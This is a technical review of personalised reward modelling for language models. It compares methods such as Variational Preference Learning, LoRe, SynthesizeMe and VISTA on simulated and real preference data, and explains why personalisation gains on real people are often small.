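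The limit remains even though a latent user variable can take infinitely many values, because the reward network has only learned how to use the values that training users produced. If a model trained on UF-P-2 were used by someone who cares only about brevity, the encoder would most likely place that person somewhere among the helpfulness and honesty users, and the scores would reflect some mixture of those two attributes.

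The embedding also limits what a model can learn. LoRe, PAL and Variational Preference Learning all build on embeddings from an existing model, which may represent a property weakly or mix it with others. Blair and colleagues showed this mixing with 875 artificial test cases, each comparing a participant's opinion with a paraphrase and with a near-copy that stated the opposite opinion. Four standard embedding models placed the paraphrase closer in only 6% to 48% of cases. When one participant had written that something "should be legal", an embedding model judged a near-copy with "illegal" more similar than a paraphrase of the same view.

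The embedding still contained the information about opinion, however. After Blair and colleagues learned a few directions from people's votes on the topic, the same embedding ranked the paraphrase far above the near-copy. Learned axes can therefore recover a preference that raw similarity hides, provided the training choices reflect it. The reward-feature model is more flexible, because training also adjusts its underlying language model. Barreto and colleagues found that re-weighting the internal features of an ordinary shared model hardly improved its predictions for new users (from 62.6% to 62.9%), while axes trained with user labels reached 70.5%.

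No method can recover information that the embedding leaves out. If two responses to a prompt have the same embedding, they have the same score on every axis, so no set of user weights can rank one above the other.

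## Why does sensitivity to small differences cost generalisation?

More axes let a model represent smaller differences between users, but the model must then estimate more weights from the same choices. Errors in those weights can reduce accuracy by more than the extra axes improve it. Learned axes also have to suit people outside the training data, and how well they do depends on how many raters (the people who supply the training choices) the developers recruit. Models with a latent user variable can instead learn to ignore the differences between users.

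### When do ten axes beat three?

Suppose a user's taste is a vector of length 1, and a model's K axes cover a share S of it. After n choices, the model's estimate of each weight contains a random error with variance 1/n. The errors add about K/n to the squared length of the estimated weight vector, which would otherwise be S. On average, they add nothing to its overlap with the user's true taste, which is also S. The expected match between the two is therefore about

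cos θ = S / √(S + K/n)

and the model agrees with the user on a share 1 − θ/π of pairs, as before.

Let three axes cover 70% of the taste and seven more cover another 3% each, so that ten axes cover 91%.

| Choices from the user | Agreement with 3 axes | Agreement with 10 axes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 68% |
| 10 | 75% | 73% |
| 18 | 77% | 77% |
| 100 | 81% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 90% |

With ten choices, the three-axis model does better, but with 100, the ten-axis model does. This is the bias–variance trade-off. Three axes leave out more of the user's taste, while ten fit more noise. With ten choices, a fourth axis improves agreement only if it covers at least 5% of the user's taste, so none of the seven extra axes is worth adding. With 100 choices, the threshold falls to about 0.9%.

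These numbers are illustrative. The crossing point of 18 choices happens to be close to the 19 comparisons that the median PRISM participant made, but it depends on the assumed noise. If each choice carried a quarter as much information, the crossing point would move to about 72.

A similar pattern appears in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods on simulated users from PersonalLLM with very diverse tastes. PReF, which lets user weights take any value, correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for seen users, with 45 choices available from each, but 81.1% for unseen users, with nine from each. A shared model scored about 90% for both groups, so PReF's personalisation improved accuracy when it had 45 choices per user but reduced it when it had nine.

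LoRe and PAL, which require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, showed almost no such gap, but neither beat the shared model. The constraint may have limited the damage from noisy weights but made the methods less flexible, though the methods differ in other ways too.

### More pairs or more people?

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a predictor's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each judge n pairs, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

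(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here the loss lies between 0 and 1. W, the within-person variance, measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same person. B, the between-person variance, measures how much the average loss varies from one person to another.

Only W is divided by n, the number of pairs each rater judges, so with a fixed number of raters the bound levels off above zero however large n gets. Similarly, interviewing the same 20 people for longer tells you more about them, but not about everybody else. As the number of raters, m, grows, the bound falls to zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

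Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 pairs, and that W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%.

| Raters | Pairs from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.148 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.004 |

Even unlimited pairs from the 20 raters would leave the bound at 0.148. The bound is lowest with one pair from each of 20,000 people, but a personalised model needs several choices from the same person. In this example, ten pairs from each of 2,000 people would be a reasonable compromise. The bound only limits the gap between the training loss and the population loss, so both could still be high.

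The formula applies to a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the data. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues add a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different predictors that training could produce. Letting predictions depend on the user increases that number. If everyone has the same tastes, this flexibility cannot lower the best achievable loss, and the model generally needs more data to reach it. It can lower that loss enough to justify the extra data when people disagree.

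The bound is less useful for deciding how many raters to recruit, because in the most general case the logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of possible users, prompts and response pairs multiplied together, which makes the bound far too loose.

### Thirteen hidden features

Barreto and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated users, because they needed to vary the number of raters and how much the raters disagreed. They computed 13 features of each response in UltraFeedback, including its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each feature, so there were 8,192 possible users. A user always chose the response with the higher total score across the features. The reward-feature model was given only the choices and had to learn its own axes from them.

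In the standard set-up, 60 raters supplied the training choices and each user had a 70% chance of liking any given feature. The test used 500 unseen users. With 32 learned axes, accuracy depended heavily on how many choices each new user supplied.

| Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

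A shared model scored 62.6%, so personalisation made the predictions worse with five choices or fewer. A product could avoid this by starting every new user with average weights and adjusting them as choices arrive. The figure for 30 choices has a margin of error of about eight points, so exactly how accuracy changes with the number of choices is uncertain.

Accuracy for unseen users rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, with each rater supplying about the same number of pairs. Meanwhile, the model's errors on the raters who had shaped the axes tended to increase slightly, because the same axes had to fit more people.

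With 32 or more learned axes, accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied, and the models with 32 and 128 axes both improved slightly as new users supplied more choices. This was less expected because, by the reasoning of the worked example, estimating 128 weights from 30 choices should produce a lot of noise. One likely explanation is that the researchers fitted each new user's weights with only a few hundred small updates, which leaves little opportunity to fit noise. The simulated users also never chose carelessly. And the 128 axes may overlap, in which case there are far fewer than 128 independent weights to estimate.

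When axes were learned without distinguishing between raters, re-weighting them gave no gain beyond the margin of error. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled choices do not capture how people differ. This is plausible, because pooled training does little to preserve a feature when raters' likes and dislikes of it largely cancel out. However, the shared model had 1,024 internal features, and ten choices are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, so noise could explain part of the failure.

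More complicated models did worse. With ten choices per user, a small neural network trained together with the new users' weights scored 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. The researchers suspected that it had too many parameters for so little data, but 100 choices per user raised the scores only to 57.1% and 56.2%, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when the prompt included ten of the user's choices.

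The reward-feature model's advantage carried over to responses from other language models. When it picked one of up to 40 new responses to each prompt, users preferred its picks to the shared model's, and this advantage grew with the number of responses. Both models lost accuracy when the raters' tastes followed a different distribution from the new users', but the shared model lost much more.

A weighted sum can represent all these users' tastes exactly. For a test without that guarantee, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as users, training on all but one and predicting the choices of the one left out. With 50 choices from the left-out user, the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. The researchers had first removed the pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than the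 original data.

### When the model ignores the user

Noisy weights make a model treat accidental differences between users as real. In posterior collapse, a model ignores all differences between users, including real ones. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that Variational Preference Learning often fails this way. The encoder gives every user the same distribution for the latent variable z, so the reward model becomes the same for everyone.

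Collapse can develop gradually. Early in training, the encoder has learned nothing, so z is mostly noise. The decoder, the network that computes the reward, receives both z and an embedding of the full prompt and response. The embedding alone is enough to predict many choices, so the decoder improves quickly by relying on it and giving z little weight. Changing z then barely affects the predictions, and the encoder gets almost no signal about how to describe users better. The penalty on z still applies and pulls every user's distribution back to the prior.

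The training records fit this account. The encoder's means and variances carried some information at first, then drifted back to the prior's values. Replacing z with random noise made almost no difference to the decoder's predictions.

A stronger decoder increases the risk because it can predict more without z. On the small pets dataset, where users differ over cats and dogs, Variational Preference Learning scored 99.7% with a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 75.3% with an eight-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, the encoder's output stayed the same even when Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices.

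Once the decoder ignores z, even a tiny penalty is enough to complete the collapse, because nothing opposes it. In these experiments z had 1,024 components. At the earlier example's 1.44 per component, the penalty for describing a user would be about 1,480, but the main experiments multiplied it by 0.000003, which reduces it to about 0.004. Raising the probability of one choice from 50% to 90% improves the objective by 0.59, more than 100 times as much, so the benefit of a useful z would easily outweigh the penalty.

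The penalty matters more when each user has supplied little data. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered collapse in federated learning, where the data stay on users' own devices. Each device has few choices, so the penalty can outweigh the evidence from them. Koo, Kim and colleagues replace the standard prior with a mixture of the distributions inferred for other users. For one base model that already strongly favoured some responses over others, they also hid its prediction on about half of the training steps, which forced z to account for the choices.

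### Mirrored users

To check whether an encoder was working, Kim and Kim created a fictitious opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every past pair. A collapsed encoder gave the user and the opposite the same distribution. In a run that had not collapsed, the mean changed sign while the variance stayed about the same. This makes sense because, in a weighted sum, reversing every choice reverses the sign of every weight.

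Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning, trains the encoder to behave this way. If μ is the mean for a user and μ′ the mean for the user's opposite, the main part of an extra penalty is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′))

This term is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, so it pushes the encoder to respond to users' choices even while the decoder ignores z. A smaller term pushes the variances to match.

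The method also passes z through a flow, a series of learned shifts and stretches that can turn a single bell curve into a more complex shape, such as several clusters of users. The encoder guides the flow with an additional vector, which the method combines with the matching vector for the opposite user. Half the difference between the two vectors, which changes sign when the choices are reversed, controls the shifts, and half their sum, which stays the same, controls the stretches. If one number in the vector is 5 for a user and 1 for the opposite user, the shifts receive 2 and the stretches receive 3. The decoder then uses z to rescale and shift each response's embedding.

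Kim and Kim tested the method on versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the simulated datasets with two and four types of user. The table gives the results for the smaller language model.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.3% | 61.6% |

With four types, Variational Preference Learning collapsed at all three penalty strengths tested, on both language models. The swap-guided method never collapsed, and its training took less than 2% longer. With two types, Variational Preference Learning collapsed only at the weakest penalty. But even when about 90% of the components of the latent variable z varied between users, its accuracy was no better than the shared model's.

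Tests that removed parts of the method gave results consistent with this. With the mirror penalty alone, 46% of the components varied between users, but accuracy reached only 57.6%. On the larger model, every version without the flow scored about 57%, while the full method scored 62.2%. Replacing the mirrored flow with an ordinary one gave 60.6%, so the mirrored users account for part of the gain and the more flexible distribution for much of the rest. Removing only the mirror penalty made little difference on the larger model but lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5% on the smaller one.

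Flipping a quarter of the choices to simulate careless users reduced the full method's accuracy only from 61.6% to 61.4%. Accuracy fell more, to 58.1%, when the method had two to four past choices per user instead of up to eight. That was just over a percentage point above the shared model.

These baselines are hard to reconcile with the results of Poddar and colleagues. With two types of user, their shared model scored 49.8% and their Variational Preference Learning scored 74.8%. A shared model must score exactly 50% if every test pair appears once for each of two users who choose opposite responses, so the two-type test set on which a shared model scored 62.3% cannot consist only of such pairs. The two papers also use different language models, but the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

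With four types of user, Poddar and colleagues reported 61.5% accuracy for the original method, almost the same as the swap-guided version. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that Variational Preference Learning can collapse and that the new components prevent this in the same set-up, but they do not show that the new method is more accurate than the original at its best. Lee and colleagues also found the original method less accurate than a shared model, at 86.6% against 90.4% for PersonalLLM's most diverse users, though they did not check whether it had collapsed.

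### Using what other users reveal

In the worked example, the ten-axis model loses with ten choices partly because it uses all its estimated weights as if they were equally reliable. Data from other users might show that the seven extra axes usually matter little, in which case the model could shrink its estimates on those axes more than on the main three. If the main three matter equally, the best shrinkage factors with ten choices are 0.70 for their weights and 0.23 for the other seven. Applying them raises the ten-axis model's agreement from 73% to 76%, slightly more than the 75% for three axes. With the right amount of shrinkage, an extra axis has little effect until a user's choices provide good evidence for it.

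Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization applies a related idea to learned axes. An encoder turns each past choice into a bell curve, then combines the curves, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice gives a position of 1 with variance 0.25 and another gives 0 with variance 1, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.2.

Each axis also has its own bell curve in the same space, learned from all the training users. The closer a user's curve is to an axis's curve, the more weight that axis gets. New users therefore get weights that reflect patterns in the population, and the calculation needs no separate fitting. However, the user's variance affects the weights only if the axes have different variances, because otherwise it adds the same amount to every distance.

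Uncertainty enters a second time in the predicted probability. If μ is the weighted average of the axes' score differences for a pair, and s² is their weighted variance, the model predicts

P(A chosen over B) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose a user has equal weights on two axes. If both axes favour response A by 2, the model predicts a σ(2), or 88%, chance that the user prefers A. If one axis favours A by 4 and the other is neutral, the average is still 2, but the prediction falls to 78%. For given weights, this adjustment for disagreement never changes which response the model favours. It can change accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of pairs on which the axes disagree.

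Among PersonalLLM's most diverse users, the method predicted 95.6% of choices by seen users and 95.1% by unseen users, so the large gap PReF had between the two groups almost disappeared. The gains were smaller on real people's choices. Overall accuracy was 61.8% on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a shared model, and 62.9% on a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 60.9% for a shared model.

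The probabilities also became more reliable in most tests. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction was right fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On the larger version of the summary dataset, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from representing uncertainty. On the PersonalLLM users, replacing the certainty-weighted combination of choices with a plain average lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing the penalty that keeps the axes apart lowered it by 3.6 points, as did replacing the learned population distribution with a standard bell curve. Ignoring disagreement between the axes lowered it by 2.7 points. Modelling the population's tastes well seems to matter at least as much as representing the uncertainty about each user's tastes.

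Lee and colleagues also varied the number of axes from 4 to 20. Even with shared information about the population, accuracy peaked at 8 axes on PersonalLLM and the summaries, and at 12 on PRISM, then declined slightly.

### Asking better questions

A developer can also reduce the noise by making each choice more informative. In the worked example, if ten well-chosen questions provided as much information as 20 ordinary ones, the ten-axis model would reach 77.8% agreement and narrowly beat the three-axis model, at 77.4%.

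Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, chose questions for this purpose in image generation. They assume that a user's taste is a weighted sum of known features, and prove, under mild conditions, that the expected squared error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information in the questions. A question gives more information about a feature the more its options differ on it, so the best set spreads its questions over all the features that matter.

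Suppose the system starts with one unit of information about each of two weights, length and informality, and each question adds one unit to one of them. After ten questions about length, the variance is 1/11 for length and 1 for informality, for a total of 1.09. After five questions about each, both variances are 1/6, for a total of 0.33.

Finding the best set is much harder when the options are images generated from freely worded prompts, because the number of possible sets is enormous. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each word or phrase should appear at each position in a prompt. This makes the problem convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best solution. Before the user has answered anything, the calculation treats every option as equally likely to be chosen. An adaptive version could revise this assumption after each batch of answers, much as PReF uses earlier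 answers to choose its next question.

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate users who wanted one of ten styles, such as watercolour, noir or medieval. Each round built up four prompts in six steps, and at every step the simulated user picked the best of four images. With designed questions, the fitted model predicted about 60% of held-out choices whether it had 10 rounds of data or 50, compared with 25% for random guessing. With randomly selected questions, accuracy fell as the number of rounds decreased. Even ten rounds required 60 choices from each user, about three times as many as the median PRISM participant made.

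## Do personalised models predict real people better than a shared one?

In tests on real people, the benefit of personalisation has ranged from nothing measurable to about six percentage points. Personalisation looks easy with simulated users because they usually have strong tastes and apply them consistently. Real people agree with one another more often and sometimes contradict themselves.

A fair test changes only whether the model is given information about who is choosing. In practice, personalised and shared models often also differ in training data or design, and either difference can affect accuracy more than personalisation does.

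### Profiles written in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes each user in a short written profile instead of a set of weights. Nobody decides in advance what the profile should cover, so it can include tastes a designer would not have listed.

A choice alone does not reveal the reason for it, so SynthesizeMe treats each explanation of a choice as a guess and checks whether it helps predict the user's other choices.

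1. A language model reads a prompt and two responses, predicts which one the user chose and explains why. It knows nothing about the user yet. The method throws away the explanations that came with wrong predictions.
2. The method does this ten times with different random selections of the user's choices. It tests each set of surviving explanations on choices it had set aside, and keeps the set that predicts them best.
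3. The language model writes a profile of the user from that set.
4. With the profile in the prompt, the method goes through the user's choices again and makes another ten attempts to find the most useful examples.

The profile and examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new pairs for that user. Because they are plain text, people can read them and developers can reuse them with a different language model.

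The check in step 2 is weak when a user has made few choices, because a wrong explanation can easily pass it. The median Chatbot Arena user in the tests supplied seven pairs, and the method sets aside a fifth of them for the check, which is one or two pairs.

PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system, and GPT-4o-mini checked the profiles against these statements. It judged that 56% of the profiles written by a 70-billion-parameter model matched their own user's statement, but also that 46–47% of profiles matched a random user's statement. The profiles therefore contain some information about individuals, but much of their content would fit many people.

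In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a text summary of each user, which a reward model uses to predict that user's choices. Their method, PLUS, trains the summariser by reinforcement learning, based on how good those predictions are, while the reward model trains on the summaries. The summariser can thus learn which details about a person are worth including. Users can also read and correct their summaries.

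Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves reward accuracy by 11–77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model, on datasets that include PRISM and the simulated pets and UltraFeedback users. These must be relative improvements, since adding 77 percentage points to a model at 50% would take it past 100%. Because the range combines simulated and real users, it does not show how much PLUS helps with real people. The project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, also reports that responses written with the summaries beat GPT-4o's default responses 72% of the time.

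### A benchmark of 854 people

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to compare methods on real choices, using data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept people with at least five preference pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to remove prompts that left little room for personal taste, such as requests for a single fact. They also removed pairs on which five language models all agreed.

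This filtering should favour personalised models, because it removes many of the pairs that are easy for a shared model. But language models can disagree about a pair either because tastes differ or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, the person's choice may be close to random, and knowing the person would not help predict it.

Half of the people served as test users. The methods could use the first 70% of each test user's choices and had to predict the rest. These are the results with an eight-billion-parameter model:

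| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuned shared model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe profiles | 67.3% | 63.1% |

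Group Preference Optimization uses a small network to predict a user's next choices from embeddings of their past ones. Variational Preference Learning infers a latent variable for each user, and PAL places each user among learned prototypes.

The shared model beat all of these methods, but it also had more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, including 43,532 entries from PRISM. The personalised methods trained on only a fraction of the filtered PRISM benchmark, which has 16,705 pairs in total. The shared model's training data also included the test users' earlier choices, though without any record of who had made them. Its six-point lead over Variational Preference Learning on PRISM therefore does not show how much personalisation worsens predictions. PAL also had only two prototypes, which may be too few to describe several hundred people.

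The last two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, because both models were trained on the same unfiltered data. Adding profiles lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets. Ryan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three model sizes and tried adding example choices to the profiles. The better personalised version beat the shared model in three of the six cases, but never by more than the margin of error. That margin was about 1.7 points on PRISM and more than five on Chatbot Arena, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. About two-fifths of the PRISM training entries also had no profile, because the people behind them had supplied too little data.

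SynthesizeMe was more useful for language models that had not been trained on these datasets. With the 70-billion-parameter model as judge, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Most of the gain came from the example choices. Without the written profile, they gave the same accuracy on Chatbot Arena and slightly higher accuracy on PRISM (57.8%). Giving this judge the person's demographic background did not improve its accuracy.

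Some of this improvement may have little to do with the individual. Examples from any Chatbot Arena user would show the judge what people on that site tend to choose. Giving the judge another user's examples would show how much of the improvement comes from this general information.

### Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition so that they could switch personalisation off inside a trained model. It uses learned axes but writes each user's weights as a sum of two parts:

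w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δ_u, is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. For example, Ana's weights on length and informality were (1, 0.2) and Ben's were (−0.8, 0.6). If the population part is their average, (0.1, 0.4), Ana's personal part is (0.9, −0.2) and Ben's is (−0.9, 0.2). Setting both personal parts to zero leaves a shared model with the same axes and training data.

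Training fits the axes and both parts of the weights together. Separate penalties discourage large values in each part, so a user's weights move away from the population's only if that user's choices justify it.

For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, the method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pre-trained reward model that supplied the embeddings. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from learning what these people had in common.

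Removing the penalty on the personal part, in case it was suppressing real differences between users, did not change the result. The personal part also did not improve predictions for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a reward direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to somebody else.

Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 people from Community Alignment and tested it on the other 60. They froze everything except the personal part, which they fitted to a few pairs from each new user.

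| Pairs from each new user | Population part only | With a personal part | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss of 1.2 points with five pairs is no larger than the variation between runs, so personalisation may have done no harm, but it did not help, even with 50 pairs. The population part alone beat the pre-trained reward model by 2.9 points on these unseen users.

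### Could the method have missed real preferences?

A method that cannot detect individual preferences would show no benefit from personalisation even if one existed, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on preferences they had planted.

In the first test, 60 artificial users with known tastes judged the same set of responses. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. A single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%.

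The second test used embeddings of real PRISM responses. The researchers picked one direction in the embedding space and removed any existing preference along it. They split users into two groups and planted opposite preferences, each half as large as the typical difference between two responses. With 15 pairs per user, the model's accuracy was about 83%, compared with 54% without the planted preferences. Directions fitted to individual users reached 88%, and a single shared direction reached 57%.

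These controls show that 15 pairs per person are enough to find a strong preference that splits people into two camps. The method may still miss weaker preferences, which the controls did not test. The only other strength the researchers planted was eight times larger. An average can also hide a benefit to a few people. If one user in 50 gained ten points and nobody else gained any, average accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, about as much as it varied between runs.

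Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the embeddings encode differently. All their embeddings came from one frozen eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on pooled choices. Barreto and colleagues' experiments suggest that such training does little to preserve the features on which people disagree. Even when the users were artificial and each had a planted direction, the method matched only about half of them to their own.

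### The fault in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues wanted to use LoRe as a baseline, and found the formatting fault in its released code that let a model spot the chosen response by its punctuation. All the learned axes had converged on the direction that detected this punctuation, so the user weights had nothing to distinguish. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected response, and the model received a pair of empty brackets instead.

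They also found a fault in the code for LoRe's optional penalty, which is meant to keep the axes close to the direction that a pre-trained reward model uses for scoring. The released code loaded that model without its scoring layer and took a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead.

The corrected accuracy of about 59% only matched that of the pre-trained reward model, which used no information about individual users. The LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence with Eldagla and colleagues that the formatting fault had affected the accuracies in their paper. Those accuracies are therefore not evidence that personalisation works.

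The fault was in how the code prepared the data, so it does not count against LoRe's design. But on correctly formatted data from Community Alignment, LoRe memorised its training pairs. It predicted 99.5% of them but only 61% of held-out pairs, three points below the pre-trained reward model. Reward Basis Decomposition, which penalises large weights, predicted 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs.

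### Disagreement leaves room for gains

Personalisation can help only when people want different things. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
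| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 5 real annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

The differences between methods reached 36% when users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, the shared model did about as well as all but one of the personalised ones. The exception, which put a user's past choices in the prompt of a seven-billion-parameter model, did worse than the shared model.

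Dong and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalisation", the gap between a shared model's accuracy and how consistently people choose. They suggest people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent. On TL;DR, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would already be right 81–87% of the time, so perfect personalisation could add only three to nine points. The simulated users of Personalized Soups are perfectly consistent but agree with the majority only 51–59% of the time, so personalisation could add more than 40 points.

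Small average gains can matter a great deal to people with unusual tastes. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices badly, while a separate model trained only on the user's own choices did well. The separate model also did better for this user than the method with the best average accuracy, which trained on everyone's choices together.

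Fitting reward models to individuals can also make them worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues trained a general reward model further on one user's choices at a time. On the Personalized Soups and PersonalLLM datasets, the model became much better at predicting the user, but its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, where there was little to learn about individuals, neither its predictions nor its test scores changed much.

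### Giving the model the wrong person's profile

The clearest gains for real people come from surveys. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a latent user variable of 32 numbers from a person's survey answers and uses it to predict other answers. It builds on Variational Preference Learning and adds Kim and Kim's mirrored users to prevent posterior collapse.

In each test, Xu and colleagues gave the model the person's own latent variable, a neutral one representing the population, or another person's.

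| Data | Own | Population | Somebody else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 848 people | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| PrimeX, 858 people | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Food2D, 300 simulated users | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |

On the World Values Survey, using a person's own latent variable beat using somebody else's by 8.7 points, so the variable clearly contains information about the individual. But this figure overstates the benefit of personalisation, because another person's opinions can push the model towards wrong answers. The 6.2-point lead over the population version better measures what a shared model would miss. That lead was 12.3 points on the questions that divided respondents most.

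On PrimeX, a survey of Americans about medicine, science and risk, the gain was about two points. The model had only each person's answers to 18 questions about abstract beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. The Food2D users choose so inconsistently that even a model that matched their tastes exactly would score only 66%, so 62.5% is close to the limit.

PAL and LoRe did nearly as well as Xu and colleagues' model on the World Values Survey, gaining 5.2 and 5.8 points over their population versions. Both had done poorly on choices between AI responses, so the dataset seems to matter more than the modelling method.

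Predicting a person's answers is easier than steering a language model to give them. When Xu and colleagues used the latent variable to steer Llama 3's answers to the same World Values Survey questions, its lead over the population version shrank to 1.6 points. On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points where the person held a minority view but lowered it by 3.7 points where they agreed with the majority. Majority views were more common, so the net gain was only about two points.

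### Answers written to suit one person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which knowing the user should matter a great deal. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators rated both as good answers in general, but on the personal points they gave the first response nearly 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

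Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. Users' lists of what they wanted included many things that most people would want, such as advice to talk to a supervisor about a problem at work. With the user's list in the prompt, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points, to 98–99%.

Existing personalised models did not come close to this gain. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, Group Preference Optimization and Variational Preference Learning scored about 67% on lifestyle and society questions, compared with 58% and 61% for a Bradley–Terry model. But the Group Preference Optimization model was given only the question and the responses, so its advantage cannot have come from information about the user. With a three-billion-parameter base, the Bradley–Terry model scored highest on all subjects, at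 69–71%.

Ma and colleagues also tested each model with and without a description of the user. Adding the description changed results by anywhere from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 7.4, and both extremes came from PAL. The models had little chance to learn the test users' individual tastes, because they had been trained on other people, from Chatbot Arena, and each test user had only one question.

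Putting a user's earlier questions directly into the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a second model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. This supports the idea behind SynthesizeMe and PLUS that a reward model can use an interpretation of someone's history better than the history itself.

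### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments compare two versions of the same model, one with information about the person and one without. The table lists their results.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Data from each person | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe profiles, PRISM | Real choices between AI responses | about 15 pairs | −1.2 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, Community Alignment | Real choices between AI responses | about 135 pairs | about 0 |
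| VISTA, PrimeX | Real survey answers | 18 answers | +1.8 |
| VISTA, World Values Survey | Real survey answers | about 130 answers | +6.2 |
| VISTA, Food2D | Simulated choices | 24 pairs | +12.8 |

The amount of data from each person does not explain the pattern. Community Alignment and the World Values Survey had about the same number of observations per person, but only the survey showed a gain. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues let their system choose its questions, and about eight answers gave 94% of the improvement from a person's full history.

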